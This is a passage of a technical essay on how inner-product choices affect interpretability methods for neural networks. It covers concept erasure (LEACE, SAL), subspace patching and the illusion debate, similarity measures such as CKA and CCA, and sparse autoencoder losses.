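The part in brackets is positive unless s = t = 0, which is LEACE.

The LEACE projection is orthogonal under the inverse covariance inner product, M = Σ⁻¹. This inner product doesn't have to be assumed, because it follows from the aim of changing the activations as little as possible.

The two successful edits also preserve the same information, because x₂ can be recovered from either result. An unpenalised probe trained on the edited activations would do equally well with either edit. The choice between the edits matters for the later layers of an already trained model, because those layers were trained on activations where x₁ and x₂ tend to be high together.

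### Erasure inside language models

Belrose and colleagues tested this by erasing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of seven language models. They compared LEACE with SAL, an orthogonal projection that also achieves complete linear erasure. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte for four of the models. The frequency baseline predicts each token from its overall frequency alone.

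| Model | No edit | Random subspace removed | LEACE | SAL | Frequency baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing part-of-speech information with SAL made all seven models predict worse than a baseline based on word frequencies, while erasing it with LEACE did this to three. Researchers using SAL alone would have concluded that the models depend on this information much more than LEACE suggests. A model that falls below this baseline has probably lost more than part-of-speech information, so even the LEACE results may overstate how much the models depend on it.

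The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the projection, because SAL also lacks the constant term that LEACE uses to preserve the average activation. The edits also took place just after normalisation, where the gains can stretch the coordinate axes. SAL's result can therefore differ between equivalent versions of a model, while LEACE's edit stays the same because Δ and Σ transform with the coordinates.

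Orthogonal projection does have the practical advantage of never making an activation longer. An oblique projection can lengthen one by a factor of up to 1/c, where c is the Euclidean cosine between v and w. This factor is 1.12 in the example, but it would be 5 if the cosine between Δ and the LDA weights were 0.2. In early experiments, LEACE made activations at some layers grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by mixing in just enough of the orthogonal projection to stop the total variance from rising. The mixture still erases the concept, but it again depends on the Euclidean product.

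Linear erasure also has limits that no choice of projection removes. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still rank the classes better than chance after erasure makes their means equal. For example, if one class always scores 0 and the other scores −1 two thirds of the time and 2 otherwise, both average 0, but the first class scores higher 67% of the time.

The paper also distinguishes erasing a concept overall from erasing it within each category of a task. For example, men and women could have the same average activation across all biographies but different averages among nurses. This may help explain why, in Belrose and colleagues' test on biographies, erasing gender reduced the gap between men and women in a profession classifier's accuracy from 0.198 to 0.084, but retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised the gap to 0.158.

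Other methods choose the rest of the edit for a different purpose. SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* analyzes, erases a concept while preserving the activations' covariance with a task label. If that covariance is (1, 1) in the two-dimensional example, the edit has to send (1, 0) to zero and leave (1, 1) unchanged. The only linear edit that does both maps (x₁, x₂) to (x₂, x₂), with a mean squared change of 1. This is larger than LEACE's 0.75, but LEACE would shrink the task covariance to (0.5, 1).

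### Searching for a subspace to patch

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS). Erasure starts with a labelled concept, whereas DAS starts with a hypothesis about the algorithm a network uses. One task in the paper is to decide whether two pairs either both contain matching objects or both contain different ones, so (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are both true. A natural algorithm first checks each pair for equality and then compares the two answers.

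To test whether some subspace stores the first answer, DAS does the following:

1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record an activation from each.
2. Multiply both activations by a rotation matrix R.
3. Copy k of the rotated coordinates from the source to the base.
4. Rotate back and let the network finish.
5. Compare its output with what the algorithm would output if its first answer came from the source.

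Gradient descent adjusts R to make the outputs match, while the network's weights stay fixed. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the outputs match.

The definition of the intervention allows R to be any invertible function, but the experiments use rotations. Rotations keep the Euclidean complement, because the coordinates DAS copies are at right angles to those it leaves unchanged.

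Suppose a hidden layer stores two numbers, p and q, as p(1, 0) + q(0.5, 1), and the next layer computes p + q with the readout vector (1, 0.5). To replace p without affecting q, we can read with (1, −0.5) and add along (1, 0). This is an oblique patch. A one-dimensional orthogonal patch has to read and add along the same direction. If it uses (1, −0.5), the output moves only 60% as far as it should. If it uses (1, 0), the patch also adds half of any difference in q to p.

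Despite this restriction, DAS found perfect alignments in both of the paper's tasks. On the equality task, it reached 100% in a network with 16 neurons per layer, while alignments that used individual neurons reached at most 73%. In a BERT model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, DAS reached 100% and alignments that used individual neurons reached at most 60%.

But high accuracy doesn't establish what the subspace represents. In BERT, what seemed to be a representation of whether one word implies another could be split almost perfectly into representations of the two words. DAS could also change the behaviour of randomly initialised networks when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) also learns how many coordinates to copy, but still uses a rotation.

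### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues showed that a successful subspace patch can be misleading. Their example is a linear network with three hidden units. It maps an input x to h = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃ = x. The first hidden unit never affects the output, and the second is always zero.

The table shows patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1.

| Patch | Hidden activation | Output |
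|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Whole activation | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Orthogonal patch along (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The last patch gives the right output without changing the third unit, the only one that normally carries the input to the output. It takes the difference between the inputs in the first unit and adds half of that difference to each of the first two units. The second unit, which the network does not normally use, then changes the output.

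To look for this in a real model, they used sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John, and break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 Small usually continues with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the feed-forward part of layer 8 contributes little to this task. They used DAS to find two directions that appeared to encode which name came first, one in the hidden neurons of that feed-forward part and one in the residual stream.

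They then split each direction into two orthogonal parts, one of which lies in the null space of the matrix that reads the activation (the set of vectors the matrix sends to zero). For the residual stream, they used the query matrices of three attention heads important for the task. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model prefers the wrong name on average.

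| Patch | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its null-space part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Null-space part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

Removing the null-space part eliminated most of the effect in the feed-forward layer, even though this part does nothing alone. In the residual stream, most of the effect remained. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend running DAS on the residual stream and checking its results in other ways. When they replaced the feed-forward weights with random ones, DAS found a direction with an even larger effect. This suggests that such directions depend little on what the layer has learned.

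They found similar effects for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, and linked them to ROME, a method that edits facts by adding a matrix abᵀ to a layer's weights. They argue that ROME chooses the edit that produces the desired output for one activation k while adding the least variance to the layer's output. This makes b proportional to Σ⁻¹k, where Σ is the uncentred covariance, so ROME uses a covariance-based inner product. Subspace interventions that closely imitated ROME had almost no effect without their null-space parts. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the edited layer originally stored the fact.

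### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion". The feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. In their replication, accuracy was about 4% in the feed-forward layer and 70% in the residual stream. They also object that the factual-recall experiment trained each direction on a single pair of facts, which probably caused overfitting.

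Makelov and colleagues argued that the low accuracy matters less than it seems to, because models usually spread a task over several components. Three components with effects of this size would be enough to change the answer. The researchers also tested the directions for the name task on new names and sentence templates.

Wu and colleagues' main theoretical objection is that the null-space test rejects directions that both sides consider genuine. In the toy network, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its null-space part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this remainder has only 20% of the original effect.

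However, Makelov and colleagues rescale the remainder to length 1, and this calculation doesn't. With rescaling, the remainder has 100% of the original effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but in this example rescaling removes the problem.

The test still doesn't work in the toy network, because the misleading direction also gets 100% with rescaling. The output depends on only one readout vector, (0, 2, 1), so both directions have the same remainder. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine direction does. In GPT-2, the feed-forward layer's output has 768 dimensions, so different directions can have different remainders and the test can be informative.

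### How much of the dispute depends on the metric

Several of the findings do not depend on an inner product. In any coordinates, patching the whole layer has the same effect, and the next matrix sends the same vectors to zero.

What remains of a direction v after its null-space part is removed does depend on M. Subtracting any null-space vector from v gives a vector that changes the layer's output in the same way, and M determines which of these vectors is the remainder. The choice matters for an orthogonal patch, which picks out a different component of the activations depending on which vector it uses. The 13.5% in the GPT-2 table was computed with the Euclidean product, and other inner products could give a different percentage. The Euclidean product is a reasonable choice for GPT-2's feed-forward neurons, since GELU rules out rotating or stretching them.

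M also determines whether the misleading patch works. Activations in the toy network vary only along (1, 0, 1). If M is the inverse covariance, with a very small constant added to the covariance's diagonal to make it invertible, patching along (1, 1, 0) or patching the third unit has almost no effect, because neither direction matches how the data vary. Patching along (1, 0, 1) works, but it is the same as replacing the whole activation. The inverse covariance therefore removes the illusion, but it also disables the third-unit patch, which Makelov and colleagues consider faithful.

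Another part of the disagreement would remain even if everyone used the dot product. Makelov and colleagues show that rotating the toy network's hidden layer can make (1, 1, 0) the unit that carries the input. Of the other two units, one then has no effect and the other is always zero. Since a rotation preserves all dot products, dot products cannot determine which description is right. Makelov and colleagues instead rely on the different roles of model components, and consider it unlikely that strong signals in one layer often cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues see no reason why activations should not vary in directions that the next layer ignores.

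Allowing oblique patches would make such illusions easier to produce. An orthogonal patch can move the activation along an unused direction by at most half the difference it reads from a disconnected one, but an oblique patch has no such limit. For example, if the first coordinate is disconnected and the second is unused, reading with (10, 1) and adding along (0, 1) moves the unused coordinate by 10 times the difference in the disconnected one. This is a good reason to restrict a search such as DAS to rotations unless there is another check on the result.

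### Learned maps and overlapping subspaces

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS with a learned invertible map that need not be a rotation. The map sends the variables to orthogonal subspaces. If it is a matrix A, these subspaces are orthogonal in the original coordinates under M = AᵀA, so training determines the metric. The paper is about interventions that produce activations unlike the model's usual ones. The misleading toy patch is one of these, because it produces (3, 2, 1), which doesn't have the usual form (x, 0, x).

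Other methods change the directions to make them orthogonal. *The Butterfly Effect of Language-Specific Components in Multilingual Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains that subtracting a projection onto one subspace can disturb an overlapping subspace that researchers want to preserve. It avoids this by making the first subspace orthogonal to the second.

*GEMS* (2026) found that orthogonalising three steering vectors, with pairwise cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, preserved the context better than using them unchanged. This supports the Euclidean default, although the comparison did not include another inner product. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) tries to isolate interventions by penalising overlap between the features of a sparse autoencoder. At one penalty strength, the autoencoder used about two thirds as many features as without the penalty.

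Wollschläger and colleagues showed in experiments on refusal that directions can be orthogonal without acting independently. Later layers can mix directions that were orthogonal at the point of intervention, so researchers have to test independence by intervening.

### Corrupting activations with noise

Even patching whole activations can involve a metric if one of the runs contains artificial noise. Causal tracing, a method for locating factual knowledge, adds Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the words that name the subject. It then restores the original activation at one place at a time and measures how much of the correct answer's probability returns. The noise is usually isotropic, meaning it has the same variance along every vector of Euclidean length one.

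If the noise is small and has covariance C, a score with gradient g has variance of about gᵀCg. For isotropic noise, this is proportional to gᵀg, the squared Euclidean length of the gradient. Noise with the data's covariance Σ gives gᵀΣg.

Isotropic noise and noise that matches the data can rank scores differently by sensitivity. Suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have standard deviations of 0.1 and 1, and two scores have gradients (3, 0) and (0, 1). Isotropic noise with standard deviation 1 changes the scores by typical amounts of 3 and 1, so the first looks more sensitive. Noise that matches the data changes them by 0.3 and 1, which reverses the order. The isotropic noise also moves the first coordinate by about 10 times its usual standard deviation, so the model may respond in ways it never does on real text.

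Replacing words in the prompt avoids having to choose a noise covariance. In the name task, Makelov and colleagues patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names, so the corrupted activations came from real text. Swapping the names changes only their order, while noise can destroy everything the affected words convey, so a component that stores the names but not their order could matter in a noise experiment and have no effect in a swap.

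## Comparing activations, layers and models

Researchers often compare activations without intervening on the model, for example to ask whether it treats two prompts alike or whether two models have learned similar things. They can't check these comparisons against a resulting change in behaviour, so the choice of inner product matters more.

### Why random words look alike

The usual measure of similarity between two activations is their cosine. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (Ethayarajh, 2019) reports the average cosine between random pairs of words from a set of sentences, at each layer of three language models. If activations pointed equally in all directions, the average would be about zero. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer.

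A cosine is hard to interpret without knowing the average for random pairs. A cosine of 0.95 between two uses of the same word is high if random pairs average 0, but low if they average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the random-pair average from each score. This sets the average for random pairs to zero, but it also lowers the maximum. If random pairs average 0.885, even two identical activations score only 0.115 after the adjustment. This complicates one of Ethayarajh's main findings, that uses of the same word become less similar in higher layers, because the maximum is also lower there.

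Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced the high average cosines to a few coordinates. A cosine is a sum with one term per coordinate, so they could calculate how much each of the 768 coordinates contributed. In GPT-2's last layer, three coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine. In layer 11 of XLNet, a single coordinate accounted for 99.6%. In two older sets of word embeddings, no coordinate contributed more than 11%.

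A coordinate that is large but nearly constant raises all cosines but gives little information about which words are similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed these coordinates and recomputed the cosines to test whether the coordinates had also determined which pairs looked similar. With one coordinate removed from XLNet's last layer, the new cosines explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, they explained 82% with one coordinate removed and 23% with three removed.

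The coordinates that dominated the cosine did not dominate the models' predictions, as measured by setting each coordinate to zero in turn and computing the KL divergence from the original predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. These models are old, but the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied create the same problem in newer ones.

### Centring, standardising and whitening

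There are three common ways to correct the cosine. Suppose the average activation is (10, 0), the two coordinates have standard deviations of 4 and 1, and their correlation is 0.6. The table compares the activations (14, 1) and (14, 0).

| Correction | M | Cosine | Changes of coordinates that preserve the cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | I | 0.997 | Rotations, reflections, uniform scaling |
| Centring (subtracting the average) | I | 0.97 | The same, plus shifts |
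| Standardising (centring, then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation) | Inverse variances on the diagonal | 0.71 | Shifts, reordering, rescaling single coordinates |
| Whitening (after centring) | Inverse covariance | 0.45 | Shifts and any invertible linear map |

Centring moves the origin without changing the inner product. It removes the effect of coordinates that are large and constant, whereas standardising also removes the effect of those that vary a lot. Timkey and van Schijndel report that after standardising, cosines agreed better with human judgements of word similarity, and the apparent decline in quality towards the last layers disappeared.

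However, standardising works only if the outliers lie along the coordinate axes. If a rotation has spread an outlier evenly over all the coordinates, their variances are similar, so standardising hardly changes anything. Whitening doesn't have this problem, but it gives the same weight to directions in which the activations barely vary as to any other.

### When the cosine is arbitrary

Recommendation systems often use matrix factorisation, which gives each user a vector a and each item a vector b and predicts the user's rating as aᵀb. As with activations and unembedding vectors, if one coordinate of every user vector is multiplied by some factor and the same coordinate of every item vector is divided by it, the predictions stay the same but the cosines change.

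Steck and colleagues (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study this problem in linear models. They find that the cosines depend heavily on regularisation and can be meaningless. If the penalty depends only on the predictions, every rescaling is equally good and the cosine is arbitrary. A penalty on the squared entries of both sets of vectors favours one scaling and so gives the cosine a definite value, but that value depends on the penalty as well as the ratings.

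*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the training objective causes the problem, not the cosine. It proves that the ambiguity disappears if training constrains all vectors to length 1. The result applies only to models trained that way, and Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

In a transformer, cosines between queries or between keys have the same ambiguity, but cosines in an RMSNorm residual stream do not.

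### Three measures for whole layers

Comparing two layers or two models is also difficult because their coordinates have no natural correspondence and may differ in number. The standard measures start from the activations of both layers on the same n examples. Let X (n × p₁) and Y (n × p₂) be the two activation matrices, with one row per example, centred columns and p₁ ≤ p₂.

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds one readout vector for each layer so that the two scores correlate as strongly as possible. It records the correlation ρ₁, then looks for another pair of readout vectors whose scores are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and so on. A common summary is the average of the squared correlations,

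(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / p₁.

Readout vectors can adapt to any invertible linear map of the activations, so CCA gives the same result after any such map.

Linear centered kernel alignment (CKA) is

‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. XXᵀ is a table of the dot products between all pairs of examples in the first layer, and YYᵀ is the same for the second. CKA is the cosine between these two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating or reflecting a layer doesn't change its dot products, and uniform scaling doesn't change the cosine between the tables.

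Procrustes distance comes from rotating or reflecting one layer to fit the other as closely as possible. The squared error that remains is

‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖YᵀX‖∗,

where ‖·‖∗ is the sum of the singular values. This is unaffected by rotations, but it does depend on scale unless we first divide X and Y by their norms. With that done, ‖YᵀX‖∗ is a similarity score between 0 and 1.

CKA uses M = I when it takes dot products between examples. With M equal to each layer's inverse covariance, it becomes a form of CCA. If we whiten X and Y so that XᵀX = I and YᵀY = I (the scale doesn't matter), then ‖XᵀX‖ = √p₁, ‖YᵀY‖ = √p₂, and the singular values of YᵀX are the canonical correlations. CKA is therefore

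(ρ₁² + ρ₂² + …) / √(p₁p₂),

which equals the CCA score when the layers have the same width. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) give this result in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, the paper that made CKA popular for neural networks.

CKA can change under an invertible map, although some papers describe it as if it, too, ignored all such maps. Cain, for example, groups it with CCA and writes that such methods tend to be more stable under these maps. If a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance and we stretch one by a factor of 3, the CKA between the layer and its stretched copy is 0.78. With 100 such coordinates, stretching one far enough lowers the CKA to about 0.1, even though the next matrix could undo the stretch completely.

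SVCCA, a popular variant of CCA, also lacks the full invariance. It first discards the principal components with the least variance and then applies CCA to the rest. Yao and colleagues note that an invertible map can change which components SVCCA discards.

### What an outlier does to each measure

CKA weights each shared direction by the product of its variances in the two layers, Procrustes by the square root of that product, and CCA weights all directions equally. To see how much this matters, take two models with 1,280 uncorrelated coordinates, one of which has a standard deviation of 20 while the rest have a standard deviation of 1. With plenty of examples, the scores are:

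| What the models share | CKA | Procrustes similarity | CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outlier | 0.99 | 0.24 | 0.001 |
| Everything except the outlier | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.999 |

CKA almost entirely measures whether the models share the outlier. CCA has the opposite weakness, because it would count 1,279 directions of noise as much as 1,279 directions of useful information. A constant outlier would not affect any of the scores, since centring removes it.

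*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a linear CKA near 1 implies a high Procrustes similarity, and that regularised linear regression can then predict one layer well from the other. The CKA may have to be very near 1, because in the first row it is 0.99 but a linear regression from one model to the other would explain only 24% of the variance. Two layers can also predict each other well and still have a low CKA.

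### The case against whitening

Kornblith and colleagues proved that a similarity measure unaffected by invertible linear maps can't distinguish between layers when there are too few examples. If two layers have at least as many dimensions as there are examples, and each layer's activations are linearly independent, some invertible map turns one layer's activations into the other's, so the measure must give both layers the same score. Whitening, for example, makes the activations of so few examples all equally far apart, which leaves no differences to compare. Comparing layers with 4,096 dimensions therefore requires more than 4,096 examples, and many more for a reliable score.

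They also argued that the scale of different directions carries information. Networks trained from different random starting points had similar large principal components. In a 64-unit layer of an image classifier with ten classes, the networks shared a subspace of about ten dimensions. CCA averages over all 64 dimensions, so the directions the networks don't share lower the score.

"Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited" tested the measures on ten copies of a small convolutional network, trained on the same photographs from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, the test finds the most similar layer in another network and counts how often it is the layer in the same position. Guessing would be right about 11% of the time. An appendix repeats the test on ten transformer encoders trained for translation, at four points in each sublayer. The table gives the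 accuracies in percent.

| Measure | Convolutional networks | Transformers, after normalisation | After the gains | After attention or feed-forward | After adding to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCA | 10.6 | 87.8 | 87.8 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA | 15.1 | 85.4 | 86.9 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| CCA weighted by projections | 11.1 | 88.5 | 88.9 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 78.1 | 83.7 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
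| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 78.6 | 95.6 | 86.0 | 73.6 |
| CKA with a Gaussian kernel | 99.1 | 92.3 | 96.5 | 89.1 | 98.1 |

The convolutional result is the strongest evidence in this section for the Euclidean product. Linear CKA was almost always right, while CCA did no better than guessing. Summarising CCA by the average correlation instead of the average squared correlation lowered its accuracy to 1.4%.

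In the transformer test, however, CCA beat linear CKA at three of the four points, including the residual stream, where most interpretability tools are used. One likely reason is that the test used 75,804 tokens, far more than the encoders have dimensions, whereas a convolutional layer can have many thousands of neurons. The Gaussian version of CKA, which compares examples by a function of their Euclidean distance, beat CCA at three points but lost to it at all four when its kernel width was set lower.

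The gains stretch each coordinate separately, and CCA is invariant to this stretching, so its results are identical in the columns before and after the gains. But the accuracy of linear CKA rises from 78.6% to 95.6%, so the learned gains contain information about the layer that CCA ignores.

### Whether training fixes the scale

Comparing separately trained networks by CKA makes most sense if training gives them similar scales. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this on linear autoencoders, which compress an input with one matrix and reconstruct it with another. The second matrix can undo any invertible map applied to the middle layer, so the reconstruction error doesn't determine that layer's scale.

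With plain gradient descent and no regularisation, none of the 48 pairs of runs reached a CKA of 0.99 or met the researchers' criterion for nearest-neighbour agreement at any finite amount of training data. Shi and colleagues prove that the scale depends on the random initialisation in this case, so more data doesn't help. With weight decay, the runs agreed reliably when trained on 4,096 or more examples.

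The results were less clear in larger networks. They trained image classifiers with a linear final part and expected pairs of runs without weight decay to disagree on nearest neighbours, but with 250,000 training images, all 96 pairs agreed. Weight decay still made the distances more consistent. Steck and colleagues found the same dependence on regularisation in recommendation models, but here regularisation helps the Euclidean product, because runs with the same penalty end up with similar scales.

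### Between CCA and CKA

Generalised shape metrics, which Alex Williams and colleagues introduced in 2021, allow partial whitening as well as full whitening or none. They start from a chosen set of allowed alignments, such as rotations, and measure the distance that remains after the best one. Unlike a raw CKA score, this is a true distance, so if model A is close to B and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C. Yao and colleagues agree that the set of allowed alignments has to be explicit, but think researchers should choose it to suit the claim they are studying, not to get a well-behaved measure.

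One family of shape metrics partly whitens the activations before comparing them. It rescales a direction with standard deviation s to have standard deviation αs + (1 − α), so α = 1 gives Procrustes distance and α = 0 gives a distance based on canonical correlations (CCA). In the outlier example, α = 0.5 shrinks the outlier's standard deviation from 20 to 10.5. Two models that share only the outlier then have a similarity of 0.08, compared with 0.24 for Procrustes and 0.001 for CCA.

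Kornblith and colleagues describe another way to interpolate, which adds a constant κ to each variance before whitening. A direction with variance λ then gets a weight of λ/(λ + κ). With κ = 1, the outlier has a weight of 0.998 and the other coordinates 0.5, whereas CKA weights them 400 to 1. Directions with variance far below κ get almost no weight, so the method limits low-variance noise as well as outliers. They preferred CKA for exploratory work because choosing κ by cross-validation takes a lot of computation and makes the meaning of similarity less clear.

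Newer comparisons of these measures also use held-out data. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) ranks measures by how flexible a mapping they allow, from matching single neurons, to rotations, to any linear prediction. It scores the fitted mappings by five-fold cross-validation, which helps with the problem of too few examples because a flexible map can fit its training examples perfectly and still fail on new ones.

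### Do different models converge?

The choice of measure is now central to a debate about whether AI models are all learning the same thing. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. As evidence, they gave images to vision models and the matching captions to language models, and counted how many of each example's nearest neighbours the two models had in common. The overlap was greater for more capable language models.

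Yao and colleagues point out that the hypothesis is neither true nor false until someone specifies which differences between representations to ignore. If we ignore any difference that an invertible map can remove, convergence is trivial by Kornblith and colleagues' theorem whenever the models have more dimensions than there are examples. The standard test uses 1,024 image–caption pairs, and many of the models have more dimensions than that. If we require all distances to match exactly, models of different widths and designs will almost never converge.

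The measures also differ in what they score by chance. *From Plato to Aristotle* gives the average CKA between two layers after randomly shuffling which image goes with which caption. It is

√(r₁r₂) / (n − 1),

where r is a layer's participation ratio, the squared sum of its variances along the principal components divided by the sum of their squares. This is roughly the number of directions the layer uses. If r is 100 for both layers and n is 1,024, the average is 0.10. For the overlap between lists of ten neighbours it is 0.01, whatever the model. CKA can therefore rise with model size just because larger models use more directions. Whitening makes this worse, because it gives every direction the same variance. Two unrelated whitened layers with 512 dimensions would have an average CKA of 0.50. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*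 (2026) also lists this sensitivity to the ratio of features to samples among the known biases of CKA.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for chance by shuffling the pairs many times and finding the score τ that shuffled data rarely exceed. They replaced each score s with (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if this was negative. Studies usually report the best match over all pairs of layers, which favours deeper models because they have more pairs to try. They therefore took the same maximum in every shuffle. Over 204 pairs of vision and language models, they calculated how strongly each measure correlated with the language model's capability:

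| Measure | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge on which examples are close to each other, but not on the overall geometry.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. The paper therefore adds a global measure that ignores exact distances. It connects all the examples in each model with a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total length, and counts the links that both trees share. This overlap also grew with model size.

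The models agreed much less on distances. You et al. gave less credit to a shared neighbour or link if the two models disagreed about its length. When a 1% difference in length removed 63% of the credit, the local and global scores both fell to only about 6% of their original values. Measuring the lengths with a metric estimated from the local covariance, which varies from point to point, left about 3%, so changing the metric didn't reveal more agreement on distances. But they kept the neighbours and links chosen by Euclidean distance, so the experiment doesn't show whether the models would share as many if a different metric chose them.

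Shi and colleagues question both studies. They found that about 88% of the links that two trees share connect an example to its nearest neighbour, so the tree measure adds little evidence of global convergence. They also argue that correcting the best match over all layers can hide a real trend in CKA, because the correction depends on whichever layers use the most directions. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction changed the rank correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85, although the family had only three sizes. When they instead corrected CKA at a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They consider global convergence an open question.

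One problem with neighbour overlap is that it depends on the size of the test set. With ten neighbours per example, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the test set grew from 256 to 16,384 images. In a larger set, the ten nearest neighbours are closer to the example, so the measure tests agreement on finer distinctions. The overlap was much more stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the test set.

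Neighbour overlap can also depend on how researchers treat extreme values. Huh and colleagues clipped them before rescaling each activation to length 1. When Shi and colleagues did the same for the middle layers of the BLOOMZ language models, both neighbour overlap and CKA rose with model size (rank correlations of 0.84 and 0.70). Without the clipping, both fell as model size increased (−0.92 and −1.00).

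## Feature dictionaries and reconstruction error

A feature dictionary splits each activation into parts, unlike a similarity score, which compares whole activations. Researchers hope that any activation is the sum of a few learned features, each with a recognisable meaning such as "Hawaii" or "text in French". They usually learn the dictionary with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose training objective contains an inner product.

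### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE turns an activation h of d numbers into m codes, with m usually much larger than d, and then rebuilds the activation from the codes:

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec.

Each row of W_enc is a readout vector that detects one feature. Each column of W_dec is the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. The function σ sets most codes to zero. In a ReLU SAE it removes negative codes, and in a Top-K SAE it keeps only the k largest. Training minimizes

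‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(f),

where S(f) is the sum of the codes in a ReLU SAE. A Top-K SAE needs no such penalty.

The Euclidean product enters in three places:

- The squared error uses M = I to decide which errors matter.
- Decoder vectors usually have length 1. Otherwise, a ReLU SAE could lower its penalty by shrinking all the codes and lengthening the decoder vectors to compensate. With unit lengths, each code equals the Euclidean length of its feature's contribution, so this length determines the penalty and influences which codes Top-K keeps.
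- Researchers match features from two dictionaries, or group the features in one, by the cosine of their decoder vectors.

### The same codes with a different loss

Suppose every activation changes from h to Ah. Yao and colleagues point out that all the codes stay the same if W_enc becomes W_enc A⁻¹, W_dec becomes AW_dec, and the decoder bias is also multiplied by A. But the error e = h − ĥ becomes Ae, so its squared length becomes eᵀAᵀAe. This equals eᵀe for every possible error only if A is a rotation or reflection.

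The error term in the new coordinates is therefore the same as an error term in the old ones with M = AᵀA. Conversely, to measure errors with a particular M, we can train an ordinary SAE on M^(1/2)h.

In the residual stream of an RMSNorm transformer, the squared error is well defined apart from the overall scale. As with penalised probes, that scale changes the effect of λ. In a ReLU SAE, doubling every activation quadruples the squared error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so the same λ gives less sparse codes.

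In *Representational Atoms*, Hu and colleagues found that SAEs trained on raw activations from Gemma-2-2B were unstable in deeper layers. Dividing the activations by their overall standard deviation fixed this. For several other models, they divided each activation by its own root mean square. This preserves directions, as they note, but it makes an error of a given size count more in the loss when the activation has a smaller norm.

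### Room for one feature

Suppose activations have two uncorrelated coordinates with mean zero, and the dictionary can hold only one feature. The first coordinate has variance 9, but a squared error of 1 along it has an effect of only 0.01 on the output. The second has variance 1, and the same error along it has an effect of 1. These sensitivities play the role of the Fisher metric. The table gives the average error for each choice.

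| Feature kept | Squared error | Error weighted by output effect | Squared error after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| First axis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second axis | 9 | 0.09 | 1 |

Minimizing squared error keeps the first axis, which accounts for 90% of the variance, while minimizing the output-weighted error keeps the second, which accounts for 92% of the effect on the output. After whitening, keeping either axis gives the same error, so the choice depends only on the sparsity of the codes.

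Dividing the first coordinate by 10 before training is enough to make an ordinary SAE learn the second axis instead of the first, so a change of units can determine which features researchers find.

### Errors that do more damage than random ones

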